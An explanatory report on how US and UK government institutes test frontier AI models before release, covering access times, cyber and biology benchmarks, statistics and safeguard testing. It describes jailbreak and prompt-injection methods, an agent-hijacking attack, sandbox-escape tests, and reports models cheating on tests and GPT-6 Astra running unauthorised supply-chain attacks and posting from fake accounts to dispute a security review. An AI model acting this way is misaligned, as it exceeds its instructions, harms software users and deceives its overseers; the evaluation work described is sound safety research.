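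US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their findings on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it on 22 October 2024. They published their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, four weeks after the release. They described their access as lasting a "limited period" without giving the number of days. In that time, staff ran trial versions of their tests on practice tasks and fixed prompts and software that were holding the model back before running the full set.

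The inspectors compared the model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, which were all already on sale. This helps them judge what a release would change. If a new model is hardly better at a dangerous task than one people have used for months, releasing it adds little danger of that kind.

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and US AISI and UK AISI published their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December. They compared o1 with the upgraded Claude and the three earlier comparison models. The institutes again had limited time for testing and did not state how long they had. They did not test safeguards this time, and their version of o1 lacked some of the protections planned for the public version.

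The table gives each model's score, with the best comparison model's score in brackets. In the hacking tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: hacking tasks, "technical non-expert" level | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK: hacking tasks, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
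| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Several of these gaps are very small. The technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) had only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so scores of 36% and 29% mean five tasks solved and four. On the American challenges, Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. o1 showed the clearest gain in hacking, solving 18 of 40 challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model solved.

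Testing an early checkpoint of o1 may also have understated the model's abilities. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes faults in how the checkpoint called software tools and formatted its output. The testers adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many tests. The faults may explain why o1 did so much worse than the best comparison model at software engineering. The institutes made no claims about other versions, so readers could not tell how well the released o1 would have done.

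On the British apprentice-level tasks, o1 scored 46% according to the technical report, level with the best comparison model, but 36% according to the overview. In the first exercise, Claude averaged 57% on the machine-learning test. In the second, Claude was one of the comparison models, but none of them exceeded 49% on that test. Either the testers left Claude out of the test or its average fell by at least eight points when they ran it again.

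The US institute tested Claude's biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude did worse than human experts on most sets of questions, but slightly better at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. UK AISI withheld its biology results for both models. The US institute also got past Claude's safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and UK AISI found that it could get past them routinely.

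The institutes said that neither report showed whether a model was safe or appropriate for release. They had spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, and they expected users to find better techniques than theirs. In the first exercise, they had also tuned their software mainly for Claude, which made Claude's lead over the other models less informative.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) says that the two institutes evaluated "a version" of the model, but that the evaluations were "not included in this report". The public therefore had to wait 13 days after the launch for the findings.

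### What system cards have disclosed since

Later system cards are more specific about how long testers had access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access periods that companies and evaluators disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some details may be wrong. The collection omits tests with no published duration. Its entries for government testers are below, with a dash where it gives no information about the version.

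| Model and release date | Tester | Version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Early snapshot | Access from 22 September, seven days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | — | Eight days, from 13 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | — | One-week window, with at least two or three days of attempts to draw out harmful behaviour |
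| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | — | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | — | One-week window |

All five entries concern Anthropic, so they show which company published durations, not which gave inspectors the most time. All five durations are less than half of the 20 business days in the European code. The Sonnet 4.5 entry has some independent support, because Charnock and colleagues also report that UK AISI had less than a week.

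Three working days is roughly enough for the lightest of UK AISI's three tiers of testing. But those three days may cover only one of several exercises. Anthropic put the institute's section of the Opus 4.6 system card with its evidence on the model's behaviour, and the institute may have tested hacking or biology separately. Anthropic likewise listed CAISI's work on Opus 4.5 under one topic, biological risk.

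Private evaluators have sometimes had longer. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, according to miclchen. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, had less time with Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* attributes the short testing periods to competition, as companies now release models a month or two apart, and says that giving outsiders only days is "not enough time".

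A system card contains only what the company chooses to publish, so it may omit an agency's testing. Transformer reports that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. But Transformer also reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline.

Inspectors may also get no access before a model's release. The Next Web, relaying a Financial Times report it had not verified, said Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access, though it gave access to comparable American organisations. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month.

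### Secret questions and trade secrets

In classified testing, staff with security clearance work on computers approved for secret material. This lets them ask a model about steps in a weapons programme. They could not type these questions into an ordinary company interface, because the questions would reveal what the government knows. NIST says the 2026 agreements support such tests but does not describe the set-up.

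If inspectors test a model on the developer's servers, they have to send their secret questions to the company. Running the model on government computers avoids this, but the developer then has to hand over the weights it wants to protect. One possible compromise is a secure site where cleared company employees operate the model.

According to US AISI and UK AISI, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts during testing and commented on how difficult and realistic the tasks were. This is a simpler way to use some government expertise. Experts who work this way can apply secret knowledge without typing any of it into the model, but they can judge only the tasks that somebody else chose.

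Developers worry about leaks of other information as well as the theft of weights. Even the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and architecture. A list of the attacks that got past a company's filters would be useful to a criminal. Inspectors who see several companies' models could accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries use routinely. The weights can stay on the company's servers while testers work through a special interface. The company can issue accounts that expire, log everything the testers do, show them sensitive documents only in a supervised room, and ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. These measures take staff time, which is scarce just before a launch.

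Secure computation, which can use a sealed part of a computer called a secure enclave, might give inspectors deeper access while requiring less trust. The American centre began working with OpenMined on confidential testing in March 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Secure computation currently requires everyone involved to be online at once, and its tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large calculations.

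### Models that need no permission

If a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can download them without negotiating access. Its testers can set their own timetable, fine-tune the model as they like and keep their test questions from the developer. But they get no help from the developer's engineers and can't start before the weights are public.

The US centre has worked this way mainly on Chinese models. Its first published evaluation, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker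 had planted to divert them from their task.

CAISI followed the same approach with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check the installation. It then tested V4 on nine benchmarks, two of which used non-public questions, and committed to the set before seeing the results. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, V4 scored 800 and the best American model scored 1,260, so the American model's odds were roughly twelve times as high.

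The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a steady gap between the US and China while CAISI shows a widening one. The suspicion of a political agenda is reasonable, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement of the first DeepSeek evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates". But outsiders can check much of the V4 evaluation by running the public benchmarks on the same weights, which they cannot do for a test of an unreleased model. They have to trust CAISI on the results of the non-public tests.

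The testers may still need permission from their own superiors to publish. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was a borderline case because Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights later, by 27 July. The British and American bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Because of the way the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of their hacking tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

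K3 never reached the most serious kind of break-in on those tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. On a simulated attack on a company network, K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had disabled the American models' filters but not K3's safeguards, which probably made little difference because the safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting the attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot has since published the weights. Both governments can therefore now run the tests they left out.

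A developer can fix an unreleased model if inspectors find a weakness in it, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. UK AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute has estimated that open models trail the leading ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. When inspectors find a dangerous ability in a closed model, hospitals, banks and power companies can use that estimate to judge roughly how long they have before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

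## How inspectors measure dangerous capabilities

Inspectors measure dangerous capabilities indirectly, because they can't let a model attack a real hospital or help a stranger make a nerve agent. They ask the model expert-level questions, give it tasks to do on a computer, have it attack a simulated network, or compare people who use it with people who don't.

Most of the tests cover three domains: cyber, biology and chemistry, and autonomy. CAISI's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a job notice for its testing team, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as national security risks to assess. UK AISI tested for the same dangers in May 2024, and also tested how well models work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Autonomy matters because a model that needs no supervision could do a lot of harm with little human labour, or escape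 its operators' control.

### Expert question sets

The quickest test is an exam. Specialists write questions on topics such as growing a virus or purifying a compound, and testers ask the model hundreds of them. Software marks the multiple-choice answers. Written answers need to be marked by a human expert or a second AI model with a marking guide. Testers compare the share of correct answers with the score expected from guessing (25% if each question has four options) and with the scores of human experts.

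Human experts score 43.3% on WMDP-Chemistry, a set of questions about knowledge related to chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that every frontier model in its comparison did significantly better. This comparison overstates the danger, because a broad exam favours whoever has read the most. A chemist who has spent 20 years on polymers may do badly on questions about toxins and still be far more useful in a laboratory than a model that answers them correctly. An exam also can't test whether someone could get the ingredients or would notice that a reaction had gone wrong.

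Exams also become less informative as models improve, because a question that every new model gets right doesn't show how the models differ. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The paper found that many tasks in biology benchmarks were no longer informative. Recent models had improved mainly on the difficult tasks, which are the ones researchers expect to matter for real-world risk.

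An average score can hide progress on the hardest questions. Suppose an exam has 80 questions that every model can answer and 20 hard ones. If a new model solves 15 of the hard questions and its predecessor solved 5, the overall score rises only from 85% to 95%, even though the new model solved three times as many hard questions.

### DualChem

The questions in a published exam can also end up in a model's training data. The US centre now has a chemistry test, DualChem, designed to avoid this. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released it in October 2026 as the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the two have worked together since 2025 under a CRADA, the same kind of contract that the centre signed with OpenMined. The government chose chemistry as the subject.

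DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected them, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions are ambiguous because the same process could produce a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident.

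Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship.

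These are the company's own figures, and outsiders can't check the private questions. Sehwag told FedScoop that the project aimed to study how much a model could help a novice. But accuracy on 600 questions measures the quality of the model's answers, and an accurate answer helps a novice only if they can follow it.

### Agent tasks

Testers can measure a model's cyber capabilities by giving it a goal, a computer and some software tools, and checking whether it succeeds. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Marking is simple because the model either finds the right string or doesn't.

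UK AISI has 95 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had a 73% success rate on them.

Soon afterwards the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% on expert tasks in its advanced suite. That gap is within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute's two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than that, perhaps because they cover slightly different sets of tasks. The scores therefore don't show which company's model is better at hacking. Testers also have to check how a model got its flags, since all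 five models in one UK AISI study broke the rules in some runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Success rates on different tasks are hard to compare over several years, so UK AISI also converts them into a time horizon. To establish how long each task takes a human expert, the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the length of task the model can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, for example, was 16 minutes, so the institute would expect it to succeed in four out of five attempts at a similar task that takes an expert 16 minutes.

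In February 2026 the institute estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate that would multiply it by about six in a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or slightly less than a threefold increase per year. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

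Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that the tests could hardly measure them. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests couldn't show the limit of its ability.

To measure autonomy, testers set tasks that a model would have to complete to escape human control. UK AISI published RepliBench in 2025 to detect early signs that models can replicate themselves. To do that, a model would need to obtain computing power, copy its own weights and keep the copy running, and testers can examine such skills separately without allowing a real escape. In March 2026 the institute added SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can break out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run it. Success in either test shows that the model can do something when instructed. Testers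 need other tests, of the model's conduct, to find out whether it would do so unprompted.

Inspectors also test agents on biology tasks. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on whether coding agents could rebuild published AI tools for biology from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool gives less protection than the laboratory thinks, because somebody could have an agent make a copy.

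### The 32-step network attack

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps, and an early mistake can block everything after it. UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges. The best known, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. The institute divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

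In each attempt, the model can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Testers record how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The institute had first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch.

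The results published in July are mainly for models that anyone can download. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far through the network as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, and that DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then, the leading American models were completing 28.5 steps, according to the Kimi K3 assessment, up from an average of 22 in April.

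The institute has a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching the industrial part, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could sabotage a factory. The newer checkpoint was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with network access that a real attacker would first have to gain. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but can't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The institute plans new ranges with active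 defences. The American order of June 2026 relies on a separate, classified cyber benchmark.

### How much ten attempts can show

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, testers have only a rough estimate of its true success rate, which may not be 30%. The true rate is the share of attempts that would succeed if testers could repeat the test indefinitely.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, puts a range around such a result:

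(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If testers repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, p is 0.3 and z²/n is 0.384. The part before the ± sign is 0.492, the part after it is 0.343, and the divisor is 1.384. This gives a lower limit of (0.492 − 0.343) ÷ 1.384 ≈ 0.11 and an upper limit of (0.492 + 0.343) ÷ 1.384 ≈ 0.60.

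| Result on The Last Ones | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the April one on The Last Ones, but the intervals overlap a good deal. If the two were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded in total, the April checkpoint would get three or fewer of those successes by luck about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, so a real improvement is more likely than the results on The Last Ones alone would suggest.

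Making four times as many attempts makes the interval only about half as wide. With 12 successes in 40 attempts, the observed rate is still 30%, and the interval runs from 18% to 45%. Question sets give far narrower intervals, such as about 63% to 71% for a score of 67% on 600 questions.

When a test ends without a single success, a simpler formula applies, called the rule of three. After n attempts with no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This bound is the rate p at which n attempts would all fail only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

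After ten failures, the rule gives an upper limit of 30% on the true success rate. The exact limit is 26%, because the rule is a crude approximation for so few attempts. If the April version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still have been as high as 26%, close to the 3 in 10 that the newer version achieved. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to show that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, which could take up to 30 billion tokens on The Last Ones.

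A model with a low success rate may still be dangerous, because attackers can try again. At a true success rate of 30%, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵), and even at 11% the chance is about 44%. On a defended network, the first failure might alert somebody and spoil the later attempts, but current test ranges don't simulate this.

The Wilson interval also accounts only for how results would vary if the same model attacked the same simulated network again under the same conditions. The model might do better or worse on another network, and repeating The Last Ones would not show that. NIST makes a similar distinction in its guidance on statistics, AI 800-3. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, describes it as the difference between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on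 the wider population of similar questions. A government needs to know the second, which is harder to estimate.

Inspectors do not yet have common rules for measuring dangerous capabilities. In early 2026 the US centre asked for comments on another draft, this one about running automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

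### Bringing out a model's full ability

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out what the model can do. Elicitation covers the instructions and tools they give the model, the number of attempts and amount of computing they allow, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets the model run commands, read the results and correct its mistakes. A strong model can score poorly with a poor scaffold. In 2024, for example, faults in how the early version of o1 called its tools may have lowered its scores.

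UK AISI's tests show how much the token budget affects results. When measuring time horizons, the institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with 100 million on the ranges. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the lower limit, and also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. On the ranges, models were still improving when they reached 100 million tokens, and UK AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger budgets. A fixed low budget can therefore understate how much better a new model is than an old one.

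The institute knows that the low limit understates what models can do. It keeps the limit so that results are comparable from year to year, and because without it the models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend but would be a poor choice for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look less capable than it is. A model that breaks into the simulated network once has shown that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it bad instructions or stopped too early. Testers have a few days or weeks, while users have as long as the model stays available and can share the tricks they find. Testers may therefore report that a model can't do something that users get it to do a month after its release. A model might also hold back on purpose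 if it recognises a test, a problem that inspectors study separately.

Testers can also overestimate the risk from ordinary criminals. Few criminals have a helpful-only model, a team of engineers to build a scaffold and 100 million tokens to use on each attempt. A capability test with strong elicitation measures the most that a model could do for anyone. Whether a particular attacker could get that much out of it depends on money, skill and the model's safeguards. The stronger test is still more useful in practice, because good scaffolds spread and computing gets cheaper.

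### Human uplift trials

In biology and chemistry, most of the danger comes from what a person does with the model's advice. An uplift trial measures this directly, much like a drug trial. Researchers randomly divide people with similar skills into two groups and give both the same task and the same amount of time. One group can use the model, while the other has only ordinary resources such as the internet. Graders who don't know which group each participant was in then score the work. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results.

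Dividing participants at random makes this the best evidence available that the model itself caused an improvement. This method also avoids the main weakness of question sets, because even an excellent answer doesn't raise the score if nobody can follow it.

But testing people is slow and expensive, so small samples are a problem here too. If a trial has 40 novices in each group, and four succeed without the model and eight with it, the success rate doubles. But the 95% interval for the 10-percentage-point difference runs from about −5 to +25 points, so the model might have helped a great deal or not at all. Researchers would need several hundred people to find out, and a developer who plans to launch in two weeks won't wait.

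Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they substitute a harmless procedure that needs similar skills, or ask for a written plan. Volunteers who work for an afternoon may also be a poor guide to what a determined group could do with a year and some money. If the people without the model may use last year's models, the trial measures what the new release adds, but if they may use only books and websites, it measures what AI in general adds, which will usually be more.

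Published trials are hard to compare because researchers often leave out details of the task for safety reasons. The US centre has begun work on a common method. NIST announced an initial public draft, SP 2400-801, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence. The American government was still consulting on how to measure uplift at the end of 2026, three years after the first inspections.

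### Harms outside the inspections

These tests are all for detecting rare and severe harms. They don't cover whether a model treats job applicants differently because of their names, reveals personal data from its training, or gives customers bad advice about debts and medicines. Such harms may affect many more people in an ordinary year than biological weapons do. Governments leave them out partly because their main advantage as testers is secret intelligence, which is of little use in finding these harms.

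The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, especially in Britain. UK AISI has published research on fraud, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, the accuracy of what chatbots tell voters, and how AI persuades people. In July 2025, it and other countries' institutes jointly examined whether agents leak sensitive information, a question close to privacy. These are mostly general studies of many models, though, and a study on fraud doesn't mean that inspectors test each new model for it before release.

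In the US, bias has come up separately, in government purchasing. The US centre agreed in 2026 to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for federal agencies, evaluate AI tools before agencies use them. At the same time, the GSA circulated a draft contract clause that would let the government test the systems it buys for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that it was unclear whether the partnership's evaluations would cover these. Even if they do, they will apply only to tools meant for agencies, so a model that only the public uses could go on sale without the government having tested it for bias.

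## How inspectors test safeguards and the model's own conduct

Most people who might misuse a model will only ever have access to it with its protections on, so a capability test alone is a poor guide to the danger from ordinary users. In a safeguard test, inspectors leave the released protections on and measure how much effort it takes to get past them. Inspectors also run conduct tests, in which they give the model a legitimate task and check whether it stays within its instructions.

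### Effort as the measure

Training, filters and monitoring protect a commercial model in separate layers. Many of the filters are classifiers, AI models that check questions and answers for dangerous content, and a company may ban accounts that repeatedly trigger them. Testers can attack one layer or the whole system, and these tests measure different things. For example, the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) target the model without its production filters, so they measure only how well the model itself refuses.

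Inspectors look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, because somebody working on a weapon would need answers to many questions. They usually measure the effort required by how long experts take to find one. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system the AI Security Institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, and protection varied between companies.

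Having to spend several hours finding a jailbreak is a real obstacle for an amateur, but much less of one for a skilled group with a budget. Only the first person to find it has to spend that time. If they publish the jailbreak, others can copy it, at least until the company fixes the weakness.

Testers can count attempts instead of hours. In some of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker gets a fixed number of tries, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. The security company Gray Swan used a similar count to test whether instructions hidden in documents or websites could make an agent act against its user. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

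### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of safeguard testing by the American and British bodies. Each account describes work that reflects well on the company that published it. Two weeks later, NIST (2025) confirmed the US centre's part and credited its research with "concrete security improvements", but referred readers to the companies for the details.

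One of the tested products was ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites for its user. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. The centre found two new security vulnerabilities. Its staff at first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

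OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. But the centre seems to have found them after the launch, so customers may already have been using the vulnerable product. Early access still helped, because the team had learned how the system worked before attacking the released version.

UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May 2025, its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. They produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed some of its products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and further trained some classifiers. It also closed gaps that let harmful material enter or leave the system unfiltered.

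By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while developing them. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, and an ordinary user who did the same would probably be banned before finishing.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against jailbreaks. The government teams found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic fixed some of them individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in the design, so the company restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Anthropic doesn't state how long any of the repairs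 took. The testers also built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one.

Both companies attribute these findings to the unusually deep access they gave testers, which included prototypes of safeguards, internal rules on what the filters should block, and versions of their models with protections removed. The unprotected versions are useful even in safeguard tests, because testers can compare a jailbroken model's vague or wrong answer with the unprotected model's answer to see whether the jailbreak obtained anything of value.

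OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse. Anthropic gave the government teams live scores from its classifiers. Instead of learning only that an attempt was blocked, a tester might see that a change of wording had lowered the score from 90% to 60%, and continue in that direction.

Criminals have none of this help, so a jailbreak that testers find in two days might take an outsider far longer. Deeper access is still worth giving when the purpose is to repair weaknesses, because testers can find more of them in the same time. But a statement such as "experts needed ten hours" means little unless readers know what the experts could see.

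OpenAI and Anthropic also both concluded that continuing work uncovers more than a single test before launch. OpenAI met with UK AISI roughly weekly for months, and Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. For one exercise on Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI had three working days, which would barely be enough time for one round of attack, repair and retesting.

### Why a failed search does not prove a model secure

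Testers can prove that a system has a universal jailbreak by finding one, but a failed search shows only that any such jailbreaks are hard to find with their methods.

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, and 100 hours of testing produce none, the rule of three puts the upper limit on that rate at about 3 per 100 hours. Suppose that 1,000 equally skilled people then each spend ten hours attacking the released model. They need only one jailbreak, but at the upper limit they would find about 300.

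More testing lowers the upper limit but doesn't bring it to zero. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards. Even if 5,000 hours had produced no jailbreaks, the same 1,000 people might still find up to six.

Assuming a constant rate also overstates how much the testing shows. Colleagues tend to try similar ideas, so the hundredth hour of a search may add little to what the first fifty found. A new technique can then make the earlier hours irrelevant. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model's resistance to manual attacks is weak evidence that it will resist a program that makes thousands of small adjustments.

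Safeguards are still useful. The calculation assumes that all 1,000 attackers can keep trying for ten hours, but a company that bans them after the first hour removes most of their chances. A system that people can break only with rare skill, and only after setting off many alarms, is much safer than one that can be broken in minutes. How much safety is enough remains a matter of judgement, and Anthropic's Fable 5 led to a dispute about it in 2026.

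### Testing whether a model exceeds its instructions

Cheating in capability tests is the simplest form of misconduct to study. UK AISI's cyber tasks require hacking, but only within a defined scope. A model that breaks into the marking system to read the answer breaks the rules and gets a score that overstates its ability to do the task. UK AISI therefore has people review the transcripts for all its published capability evaluations. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of the reported results include successful cheating, though reviewers could have missed some.

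In September 2026 the institute published a more elaborate test, on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The test ran entirely in a simulation, including what looked to the model like the internet, with the developer's cyber classifiers off. The institute tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment, particularly through supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install or build into their own products.

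Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented people to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. When a security review correctly identified a problem, Astra posted comments from fake accounts to dispute its finding.

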